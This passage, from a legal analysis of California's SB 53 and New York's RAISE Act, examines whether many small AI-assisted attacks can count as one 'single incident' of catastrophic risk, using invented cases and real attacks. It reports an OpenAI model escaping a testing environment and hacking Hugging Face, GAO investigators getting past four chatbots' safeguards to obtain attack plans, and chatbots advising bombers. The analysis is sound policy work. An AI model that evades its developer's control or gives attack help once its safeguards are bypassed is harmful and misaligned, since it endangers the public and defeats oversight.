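# Whether many small AI-assisted attacks can meet the catastrophic-risk threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

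## The two laws and the words that decide the question

California and New York have each passed a law on the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 and a thorough rewrite on 27 March 2026. The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both are mainly disclosure laws that require developers to explain how they manage "catastrophic risk" and to report serious incidents to the state. Their definitions of that risk are almost identical. The harm must come from "a single incident" that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does property damage above $1 billion.

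Those words fit the disasters people usually have in mind, such as one release of a pathogen or one attack on a power grid. They are harder to apply when a model helps with many small attacks, perhaps only slightly each time. Forty attacks with three casualties (in this report, people killed or seriously injured) each would total 120, well over the threshold, if the law counts them together. Whether such a series can count depends on a few words that neither legislature defined.

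### What turns on the definition

Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

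Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers: a published safety framework, a report with each new model, risk assessments for the state, and incident reports. New York's law imposes the same four with different deadlines. The details below come from the text of each law, using the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and, for California, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI legislation.

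| Duty | Who owes it | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least yearly | Review at least yearly |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | At or before deployment | At or before deployment |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state office agrees to |
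| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination or a reasonable belief |
| Maximum civil penalty | Large frontier developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Every row depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. A frontier AI framework is, by definition, a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". If a run of small attacks is not a catastrophic risk, a developer may leave it out of the framework, the assessments and the summaries, and the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not cover what the developer says about it. If the run does count, leaving it out can cost a large developer money. The definition also affects reporting after the event, because one of the four kinds of "critical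 safety incident" is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

SB 53 also uses the definition of catastrophic risk to protect whistleblowers. An employee whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk, and the developer may not retaliate. This part of the law uses "foundation model" where the main definition uses "frontier model", so the protection also covers reports about models below the computing threshold.

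Neither law makes a developer pay for the deaths, and neither forbids the release of a dangerous model. The 2025 text of RAISE (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) barred a large developer from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the 2026 amendment dropped that ban. Only the state attorneys general can sue for the penalties. The definition therefore mostly affects what a developer has to look for, write down and report.

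### The definition, element by element

The definition of catastrophic risk is one long sentence containing a list. It appears in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code and section 1420 of New York's General Business Law. The wording is nearly the same in both, apart from "fifty" in one and "50" in the other.

The definition opens with "a foreseeable and material risk". Because it covers future harm, a developer has to assess whether the definition is met before anything has happened. The incident-reporting duty then requires a similar assessment of actual harm. Neither law gives a probability or any other measure of how foreseeable the risk must be. The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which includes models the developer has never released.

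Under both laws, the risk must be that the developer's activity "will materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the sole cause, and the wording does not clearly require it to be the main one. The same sentence uses "material" to describe the size of the risk and "materially" to describe the developer's share in the harm, and the legislatures defined neither term.

The harm must also reach one of two levels: "more than 50 people" killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. On the natural reading, the dead and the seriously injured are counted together, so 20 killed and 31 seriously injured would be enough, but a total of exactly 50 would not. Official summaries are sometimes less precise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, at one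 point describes the threshold as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which leaves out the injured. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. An assessor cannot combine casualties with property damage, so an attack with 45 casualties and $900 million in damage does not meet the threshold.

The harm must arise "from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", and a list of three kinds of conduct comes after it:

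- giving "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engaging, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Neither law defines "single" or the word "incident" by itself. The definition of "critical safety incident" determines which events a developer reports but gives no rule for counting attacks. The list of conduct doesn't include explosives or drones, an important omission for the attacks at issue here.

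The definition ends with three exclusions. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Neither does a risk from lawful federal government activity. Harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software does not count if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

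The statutory text is more reliable than summaries of it. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm alert, gives the right number but attaches the condition "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" to the evasion of control. In the law, that condition belongs instead to one of the four kinds of critical safety incident, so an assessor who worked from the alert would apply a stricter test than the legislature enacted.

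### From 100 people to 50

Both states began with a threshold of about 100 people. New York's legislature passed the 2025 RAISE text in June of that year, with a threshold of "one hundred or more people" for what it called "critical harm". California's draft of 8 July 2025 already used the term "catastrophic risk" and set the threshold at "more than 100 people", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 16 July hearing. That draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". By the draft of 5 September, the threshold was 50 and only harm from a single incident counted.

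| Text | Key dates | People killed or seriously injured | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July draft | 8 July 2025 | More than 100 | Catastrophic risk |
| SB 53 as enacted | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | More than 50 | Catastrophic risk |
| 2025 RAISE text | Signed 19 December 2025; since replaced | 100 or more | Critical harm |
| Amended RAISE Act | Signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 50 | Catastrophic risk |

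It is not clear from the committee papers why California halved the number. The September analysis lists amendments that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, but the new threshold is not among them, since a lower number widens the definition. Other changes narrowed it. The July draft covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", and to commit serious crimes with "limited human intervention". The enacted text drops assistance with a cyberattack and covers a model's conduct only if there is no meaningful human oversight. The lower number therefore doesn't show that the legislature wanted the law to cover smaller incidents in general.

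New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the 2025 text of the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026, passed its second chamber on 11 March and became law when she signed it on 27 March. It repealed the earlier article and replaced it with one modelled on California's SB 53.

The belief that New York still uses 100 people comes from lawyers who wrote about the deal before the amendment had passed, some of whom guessed at its contents. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, another law-firm note, says it describes the final version and correctly predicts the $500 million revenue test, but it defines critical harm as death or serious injury to "100 or more people". The amendment removed both that number and the term "critical harm". From 1 January 2027 the New York figure is more than 50, as in California. The difference matters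 for three of the four invented cases below, whose totals of 60, 75 and 90 are above 50 but below 100.

### Who decides what the words mean

We found no court ruling, regulation or official guidance interpreting the definition as of late November 2026, though some may exist. Their absence would not be surprising, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and New York's RAISE Act has not yet taken effect. The incident reports that might lead to a dispute are also exempt from California's public records law.

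California also did not expressly assign any agency to settle the meaning. The Department of Technology's annual review, first due by 1 January 2027, covers only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, and the department can only recommend changes. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may make regulations that accept federal reporting rules in place of the state's own. The closest thing to an official interpretation is the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in which staff listed the casualty and damage figures and wrote that such harm "must arise from a single incident". A court might consult that sentence as legislative history but would not be bound by it.

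New York's amended Act, unlike California's law, authorises a new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". This power looks broad enough for a rule on how to count incidents, though a rule could not rewrite the statute. So far the office has dealt with administration. It has opened a registration portal, and the department's guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on 17 November Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the Act. A research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

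For now, the developer is the first to apply the definition. Its staff choose the capability thresholds in the framework and decide whether the risk assessment should cover a series of small attacks. After an attack, they decide whether there is anything to report. Under SB 53, the developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York's 72-hour deadline can also run from when the developer learns facts sufficient for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company gains less there by delaying its decision about whether one did.

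Both laws leave room for a narrow reading. The ban on misleading statements does not apply to statements a developer made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that openly reads "single incident" as one explosion at one place, and has an argument for that reading, would be hard to fault for what it publishes. But the exemption covers only statements, so the company could still face a penalty for not filing a report if a court later read the term more broadly. Members of the public can also submit reports, although the state need not review them.

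In the summer of 2026, OpenAI admitted that one of its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack and that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called that a mistake. OpenAI also asked for the law to go further. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company proposed monitoring models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would extend the law to a new type of event, but it would not change how anyone counts casualties across several attacks.

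### Four cases and the order of the steps

Four invented cases put pressure on different parts of the definition.

| Case | What happens | Casualties in all | Most in one attack or at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unconnected plotters | 40 people who do not know each other use one chatbot for 40 attacks | 120 | 3 |
| The bombing cell | One group uses a chatbot for 12 bombings over three weeks | 90 | 14 |
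| The drone run | One AI agent, without meaningful human oversight, sends 30 drones against 10 sites in one night | 75 | 12 |
| The assembled plot | Humans direct one attack, and models from three developers each supply part of the help | 60 | 60 |

The cases of the plotters, the cell and the drone run depend on aggregate harm, meaning casualties or damage added up over several attacks. The assembled plot causes more than 50 casualties in a single attack, but the model's uplift is harder to establish. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, over what other available means would have allowed. Distributed uplift is uplift that is small in each case and spread over many attacks, or over many pieces of help to one attack. The plotters' case may also involve distributed uplift, if the chatbot gave each of them only a little help.

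An assessor should first ask what the model did and whether that conduct is on the statutory list, because a case that doesn't meet this requirement fails regardless of the death toll. The assessor should also check the exclusion for publicly accessible information at this step. The next question is whether the attacks make up a single incident. The assessor should start with the statutory text, but it gives only limited guidance, so fields such as insurance, which have long had to decide when several losses are one event, can help. Finally, the assessor should ask whether the model materially contributed, and how anyone could measure a contribution spread thinly over many attacks. A series that fails any of these tests may still trigger other duties or legal claims, and legislators who want such a series to count will need different wording.

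## Establishing what the model did and whether the law lists it

To classify an attack, an assessor has to know what happened in it. In the real cases so far, the facts about the attacker and the victims are usually clear within weeks, but the chatbot's contribution is the least certain part.

### What to record about each attack

The assessor should record each attack separately, even when several look like parts of one campaign. An assessor who merges them at the start will lose the facts needed to decide later whether they form a single incident.

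| Field | What to write down | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of the attack; dates of the exchanges with the model | Shows the gaps between attacks, and whether either law was in force |
| Place | Each site; where the developer offers the model | New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state |
| People | Who planned, supplied and carried out the attack, and whether they knew each other | Shows who directed the model and what links the attacks |
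| Casualties | Dead and seriously injured at each site; minor injuries and dead attackers separately | Only death and serious injury count |
| The model's part | Product and model version; what the user asked; what the model answered or did; any safeguard the user bypassed | Decides whether the conduct is on the list |
| Evidence | Chat logs, forensic reports, sworn statements, the developer's account | Shows how firm each of the other entries is |

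Counting casualties is complicated because neither law defines "serious injury" or excludes attackers from the people whose deaths count. The safest approach is to calculate the total both with and without the attackers.

Establishing the model's part takes even more care, because police tend to name a product, such as ChatGPT, and a single product can run on many models, some of which may fall below the laws' computing threshold. The record should also cover help from other sources. New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm, according to the text published by the New York State Senate, and a developer will use that right if an accomplice supplied the materials.

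The two states require much less than this in an incident report. A developer must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. The reasons are the hard part, and the fuller record supports them. A developer assessing a future risk can fill in the same fields for a hypothetical attack.

### The documented attacks

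On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the blast, which caused minor injuries to seven people and almost no damage to the hotel, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). Under the statutory test, the attack caused no casualties, or one if the attacker's own death counts.

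Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition, the law on fireworks and how to buy a phone without identifying himself, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, thought it was the first case in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device. TRT World's *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast* reports that officials did not disclose what ChatGPT had told him about explosives or firearms. The only public account of the answers comes from OpenAI, which said that ChatGPT gave information "already publicly available on the internet" and warned against harmful or illegal activities, according to The News International's *Suspect used ChatGPT in Cybertruck blast in Las Vegas*. If that is right, the exclusion for public information might be enough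 to rule the case out. An assessor would want to see the logs before relying on OpenAI's account, since the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

The evidence on the Palm Springs bombing is weaker where the chatbot is concerned. On 17 May 2025 Guy Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in the Californian city and detonated it. He died, and CBS News reports that four other people were injured. How badly is not clear, so the attack caused at most five casualties, and none if those injuries were minor and the bomber's own death does not count. Federal prosecutors charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying him with large quantities of an explosive precursor. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* sets out a sequence of events from the affidavit:

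- In late January, records from an AI chat application show Bartkus researching how to make powerful explosions.
- Three days later Park arrived at his home and stayed for two weeks, during which the two men ran "experiments" in a garage.
- Days before the attack in May, Park paid for a further shipment.

These are unproven allegations in a criminal complaint. Even if they are true, almost four months passed between the chat and the bomb, with a human supplier and hands-on trials in between. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (OPB, 2025) reports that investigators could not "conclusively" establish what the explosive mixture contained, so it is uncertain whether Bartkus built the device he had asked the chatbot about. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the system only as an "unknown large language model".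 Because no product is named, there is no developer's statement to weigh, and nobody outside the investigation can say whether the model was above the computing threshold.

A 2025 shooting at Florida State University belongs with these bombings because it led a prosecutor to examine the chatbot's conduct as if it were a person's. The gunman killed two people and injured five. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that, according to his chat logs, he asked ChatGPT about the gun, the ammunition and the time of day when he would encounter the most people on campus. The widow of one victim has sued OpenAI, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (2026).

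All three attacks happened before SB 53 took effect, so none could have created a duty under it. They were also very small by its standards. Together they caused 13 casualties, even counting the two attackers who died and every injury that might have been serious.

### Other plots, and the nearest thing to a campaign

Less is public about the other cases. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* counts at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. One of the most recent involved a Montreal teenager whom police arrested in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a Finnish 16-year-old who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before stabbing three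 classmates in May 2025. It also notes the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over which a victim's family has sued OpenAI. In November 2026 police raided the flat of a "doomsday prepper", and 80 properties had to be evacuated. The Conway Daily Sun's headline, *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026), leaves the chatbot's role as a question, and an assessor should also treat it as unresolved.

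As far as has been reported, the attacker in each of these cases acted alone or nearly alone. These cases resemble the hypothetical one of 40 unconnected plotters who use the same chatbot more than an organised campaign.

The closest real parallel to a campaign comes from Nigeria and its neighbours. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, studied how the armed group Boko Haram and its rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province, use AI. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to dexteringram's newsletter *The handler was the app*. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, reports her finding that the groups have specialised units and internal training for AI, and that AI has helped them plan attacks and fix problems with weapons. Members used ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, which come from three developers.

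Some of the help was mundane and not very good. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes fighters who used AI to learn how to jump trenches on motorcycles. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump. In the same article, Juelich says Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", although some former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons.

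Her study is valuable because it covers an organisation over time, while the other cases are single attackers. It could not fill in the table above, though, because interviews with former members can establish that a group used chatbots often but not which answer went into which attack. Without that, an assessor can't attribute a casualty figure to any model.

### No drone attack so far, but plans for one

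None of the court papers, police statements and news reports cited here describes a drone attack by a private person who had help from an AI model, though such an attack may have happened. The drone run, the invented case in which an AI agent sends 30 drones against 10 sites in one night, therefore goes well beyond anything these sources document.

The closest evidence comes from tests. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They asked two of the chatbots for help planning a mass-casualty bombing and the other two for help planning an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests or otherwise resisted, but the investigators got around each one's safeguards and obtained usable information within 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's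 *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

Press accounts disagree on whether one or both of the grid plans used drones. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) says both did. An Associated Press story carried by WFTV, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), says one used drones and the other firearms. The AP account is more specific about each plan and is probably correct.

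GAO called the plans "largely viable", but its investigators had assembled them from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), OpenAI objected that GAO's report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the rest. Anthropic, which makes Claude, questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. These objections concern how much the chatbots helped and do not undermine the finding that a determined user could get an attack plan from all four.

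The tests help show whether a risk is "foreseeable," as the definition of catastrophic risk requires. After GAO released its report in November 2026, a developer would struggle to claim that it could not foresee someone using its chatbot to plan a bombing. But the kind of help the model gave must also be on the statutory list, and most of the cases do not meet that requirement.

### Sorting the cases under the list

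This section uses short names for the three kinds of listed conduct. The *weapons item* is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The *autonomy item* is a model carrying out a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes without meaningful human oversight. The *evasion item* is a model evading control.

Suppose a person asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, gets a useful answer, builds the bomb and sets it off. The weapons item does not apply because the bomb is a conventional explosive. The autonomy item does not apply because the person directed the attack throughout, deciding what to ask, what to do with the answer and when to attack. The model answered the user's question, so it did not evade the user's control, and on the ordinary meaning of the words it did not evade the developer's either. The result is the same if the person uses a drone instead of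 a bomb, and it does not depend on how many people die.

Assume that the attacks in the invented cases all use conventional explosives or drones. The real and invented cases then sort as follows.

| Case | Casualties | Who directed the attack | The model's part | Listed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0 or 1 | One man | Answered questions | No |
| Palm Springs | 0 to 5 | One man, with an alleged supplier | Answered questions; model unknown | No |
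| Florida State University | 2 to 7 | One man | Answered questions | No |
| Boko Haram and its rival faction | No figure | The groups' members | Helped with planning and weapons | No |
| GAO tests | None | Investigators | Supplied material for plans | No |
| The unconnected plotters | 120 in 40 attacks | 40 separate people | Advised each of them | No |
| The bombing cell | 90 in 12 bombings | One group | Advised the group | No |
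| The drone run | 75 at 10 sites | An AI agent | Sent the drones | Probably, if nobody supervised it |
| The assembled plot | 60 in one attack | Humans | Three developers' models each gave part of the help | No |

The assembled plot shows most clearly how much this step matters. All 60 casualties come from one attack, so there is no need to add up casualties across attacks, but the plot still falls outside the definition because the law doesn't list what the model did. An assessor who started with the casualty figures would have spent time on a case that the list already excluded.

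The drone run is different because the model does more than advise. A human who sent armed drones at 10 occupied sites would be guilty of murder and assault, so the agent's conduct fits the autonomy item if the agent ran on a frontier model and acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Whether a human was sufficiently involved is a question of fact, but if any one of the three was present and meaningful, the law does not list the conduct.

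If someone gives the agent a general aim and goes to bed, and the agent chooses the sites and launches the drones, that should pass. If the person picks all 10 sites and approves every launch, it should fail, because the agent is mostly carrying out the person's decisions. A case in between is one where the person picks the sites in the afternoon and leaves the rest to the agent overnight. This should probably pass too, because an instruction given beforehand isn't oversight of what the agent does later, particularly if nobody was in a position to stop it. A developer would say that choosing the targets was the most meaningful intervention possible, and neither law settles the point.

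Oddly, this means that the more closely a terrorist supervises the agent, the less likely the law is to cover the attack. One could argue that an attacker's supervision isn't "oversight" because the word means supervision by someone trying to prevent harm, which fits how people who work on AI safety use it. But the statutes describe the overseer only as "human", and they also include "intervention", which doesn't imply preventing harm.

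The autonomy item's list of crimes also limits which attacks can meet the $1 billion property threshold, because it omits arson, vandalism and sabotage. If an unsupervised agent used drones to wreck a dozen substations and hurt nobody, it could cause billions of dollars in damage without doing anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft. The item would cover the same agent if it shut the substations down by hacking them. Physical attacks therefore generally can't meet the property threshold unless the agent also endangers people, demands money or has escaped someone's control.

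### Arguments for a wider reading

A lawyer who wanted the plotters or the cell to count has several arguments, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest argument is that a bomb is a chemical weapon because it works by a chemical reaction. Neither state defines "chemical weapon", but the term has a settled meaning elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, defines them by the toxic effects of chemicals on living things. The federal law against using weapons of mass destruction covers bombs and toxic chemicals in separate paragraphs. A court would be very unlikely to treat ordinary explosives as chemical weapons. This reasoning would not apply to a bomb that spread a toxic agent or radioactive material, or to a drone that carried one, so the record should include what the device contained.

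A better argument starts from the law on accomplices. In California, a person who aids and abets a murder is guilty of murder. On this argument, a human who gave the bomber the chatbot's advice would have committed murder, so the autonomy item should cover the chatbot's conduct. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, reasoned similarly when he announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the university shooting. He asked what would follow "if it was a person on the other end", Michigan Public reports. The argument for a lack of oversight is that nobody at the developer was reading the chat.

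There are three replies to this argument. First, an accomplice has to know what the attacker intends and mean to help, so a shop assistant who explained the law on fireworks to Livelsberger would have committed no crime. The argument therefore works only where the user made the purpose plain. Second, the evasion item refers to the "frontier developer or user", while the autonomy item refers to "human" oversight without saying whose. The natural reading is that any human's oversight counts, including the user's. Third, the drafting history suggests that the law does not cover mere help, since California's legislature dropped assistance with a cyberattack from the July 2025 draft. In the enacted text, the word "assistance" appears only in the weapons item, which would be almost redundant if the autonomy item covered every unsupervised answer that helped a killer.

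The argument with the most support in the text is that a model evades its developer's control when a user gets round its safeguards. Developers train their chatbots to refuse requests for help with bombs, so a model that gives such help does what its developer tried to prevent. The words "developer or user" suggest that a model can evade one while obeying the other, and the evasion item does not require anything further, such as deception by the model. GAO's findings provide some factual support. Kevin Walsh, who spoke for the agency about the tests, said that the products were "not fully in the control of the companies" operating them, according to FedScoop.

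Walsh was describing the products, not interpreting a statute, and his description fits the statutory wording badly. The list covers things that "a frontier model" does, but in a bypass the user does the evading. California's legislative findings, in the copy held by AGORA, refer to risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples, which correspond roughly to the three items on the list. Loss of control, the counterpart of evasion, is a malfunction, while a user tricking a chatbot is a malicious use. (New York's findings omit the examples, so this point carries less weight there.) A clear case of evasion would look more like the Hugging Face hack of 2026, in which an OpenAI model got out of a testing environment.

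The consequences of the safeguard argument also count against it. Both laws require developers to report any "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of casualties. If bypassing a safeguard counts as a loss of control, developers would have to report even a single stabbing planned with a chatbot whose safeguards were bypassed. Some people would welcome that, but it would leave little effect for the list's other limits, on the kind of weapon and the degree of human involvement, because a person seeking help with a serious attack will usually have to get round a safeguard first. Neither legislature is likely to have written those limits so carefully and then removed them with a nine-word clause.

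Even if a court accepted the argument, it would need proof of a bypass. No public evidence shows one in Las Vegas or Palm Springs, and OpenAI's account of Las Vegas implies that none was necessary. For the 40 unconnected plotters, an assessor would have to examine each person's chat logs and might find that 15 tricked the chatbot and 25 simply asked it.

A conventional bombing could also meet the definition, without stretching any of its words, if an AI agent engaged in listed conduct as part of the same attack. The casualties must arise from an incident "involving" a model that engages in listed conduct, but the definition doesn't say that this conduct must itself cause the deaths. Suppose the bombing cell also told an AI agent to keep the emergency phone lines down, and the agent hacked the phone network without supervision while the bombs went off. The incident would then involve an unsupervised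 cyberattack, although conventional bombs caused the casualties. The developer's model would still have to contribute materially to those casualties, and the hacking would have to be part of the same incident as the bombing. An online fraud that an agent ran months earlier to pay for the explosives would be much harder to count as part of that incident. An assessor should therefore record everything the model did, not only its advice about the weapon.

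Except for such mixed attacks, the narrow reading is stronger for human-directed bombings and drone attacks. A court might disagree, and a cautious developer could choose to assess these risks anyway. But under the present wording, a campaign of small conventional attacks by people who used a chatbot for advice will usually fail this requirement, regardless of the number of casualties.

The following sections assume that all four invented cases pass this step, because the words "single incident" and "materially contribute" also need testing. The assumption would be true if the plotters, the cell and the humans behind the assembled plot had used a toxic agent made with a model's expert-level help. The weapons item would then cover their attacks, and every casualty figure could stay the same.

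## Reading "single incident" in the statutory text

The bombing cell caused 90 casualties, but no one bombing caused more than 14. Whether the 90 count together depends on whether the words "arising from a single incident" in the definition of catastrophic risk limit the casualties or only the property damage, and on what counts as an incident.

### Casualties, property damage or both

The relevant part of the sentence has three pieces. They come in the same order in California's law and in New York's, as the New York State Senate publishes it:

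- the casualties, with the figure of more than 50 people;
- the property damage, with the figure of more than $1 billion;
- the phrase "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing" something on the list of conduct.

The phrase "single incident" could apply to deaths and injuries as well as property damage, or only to property damage, the harm next to it in the text. If it applies only to property damage, the 120 casualties of the unconnected plotters would count together.

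A rule of interpretation supports each reading. Under the last-antecedent rule, a qualifying phrase at the end of a list normally applies only to the item just before it. The leading California case is *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982), which concerned a statute that gave police officers the right to appeal punitive action. Its list of such actions included dismissal and demotion and ended with "transfer for purposes of punishment". The California Supreme Court held that "for purposes of punishment" applied only to transfers, so a demoted officer could appeal whatever the purpose of the demotion. New York lawyers usually cite section 254 of McKinney's *Statutes*, a commentary on interpretation that the state's courts often rely on. It gives the same rule, with an exception where the intent of the statute is clearly different.

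The series-qualifier rule supports the opposite reading. Under this rule, a closing phrase modifies every item in a list if the items are parallel and the phrase suits them all equally well. The California Supreme Court accepted this principle in *People v. Corey* (1978), and the exception in section 254 allows for it in New York. The US Supreme Court has used both rules in recent years, applying the last-antecedent rule in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016) and the series-qualifier rule in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Those decisions don't bind a state court interpreting state law, but they show that neither rule applies automatically.

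Punctuation slightly favours the property-only reading, because neither legislature put a comma before "arising". In *White*, the court treated a comma before the closing phrase as a sign that the phrase covers the whole list.

If a court applied "arising from a single incident" only to property damage and not to casualties, the list of conduct would also apply only to property damage, because it depends on the word "incident". Any foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model would contribute materially to 51 deaths or serious injuries would then be a catastrophic risk, whatever the model did. Bad medical advice that seriously injured 51 patients over a year could be enough. It would be strange to require conduct such as expert help with a nuclear weapon when the harm is a billion dollars of property damage, but no particular conduct when the harm is death or injury. Murder and assault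 would also be odd entries in a list that applied only to property damage.

A lawyer for the plotters' victims might argue, as a compromise, that casualties must involve the listed conduct but need not arise from a single incident. The court would then have to read "involving a frontier model doing" as describing the deaths, although the phrase directly follows "incident". The last-antecedent rule ties the phrase to "incident", so the lawyer would be relying on the rule for one phrase and rejecting it for the next.

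The 2025 RAISE text also helps here because its sentence had the same structure. In the New York State Senate's copy, critical harm is death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of damage "caused or materially enabled by" a large developer's use, storage or release of a model. There is no comma before "caused". If that phrase had applied only to the damage, 100 deaths unconnected to any developer would have counted as critical harm. The legislature can't have meant that, and it used the same structure again in 2026.

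California's legislative history supports this reading. In the September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the sentence limiting "such harm" to a single incident follows two bullet points, one for casualties and one for damage, so it plainly refers to both. The staff copied much of this passage from their July analysis, including some terms the bill no longer used, such as "large developer". But they shortened the part about incidents to match the new wording, so that part was not simply carried over.

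A court should therefore apply the single-incident limit to casualties as well as property. Unlike the alternative, this reading also requires the casualties to arise from the listed conduct.

Some summaries obscure the point. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* puts a comma between the casualties and the $1 billion, which may lead readers to apply "arising from a single incident" only to the money. The statute does not have that comma, so the comma is not evidence of what the statute means. The summary also says that the model's development or use "will result in" the harm, while the statute requires only a material contribution.

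### What counts as the incident

The word "single" rules out reading "incident" as plural. Without it, a lawyer could have argued that "an incident" meant "an incident or incidents", because New York's General Construction Law provides that words in the singular include the plural, and California's codes contain similar provisions. The word doesn't settle how large one incident can be.

There are at least three candidates: each attack, one continuous run of the model, and the model's whole deployment.

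The widest reading treats the whole deployment as the incident, so everything that goes wrong because a developer released a particular model is one incident, and all 120 of the plotters' casualties count. The word "single" would then have almost no effect beyond stopping an assessor from adding together the harm done through different models. The statutory definition also mentions deployment separately, as one of the developer's activities that may contribute to the harm. If the incident were the deployment, the definition would cover a deployment that contributes to harm arising from that same deployment.

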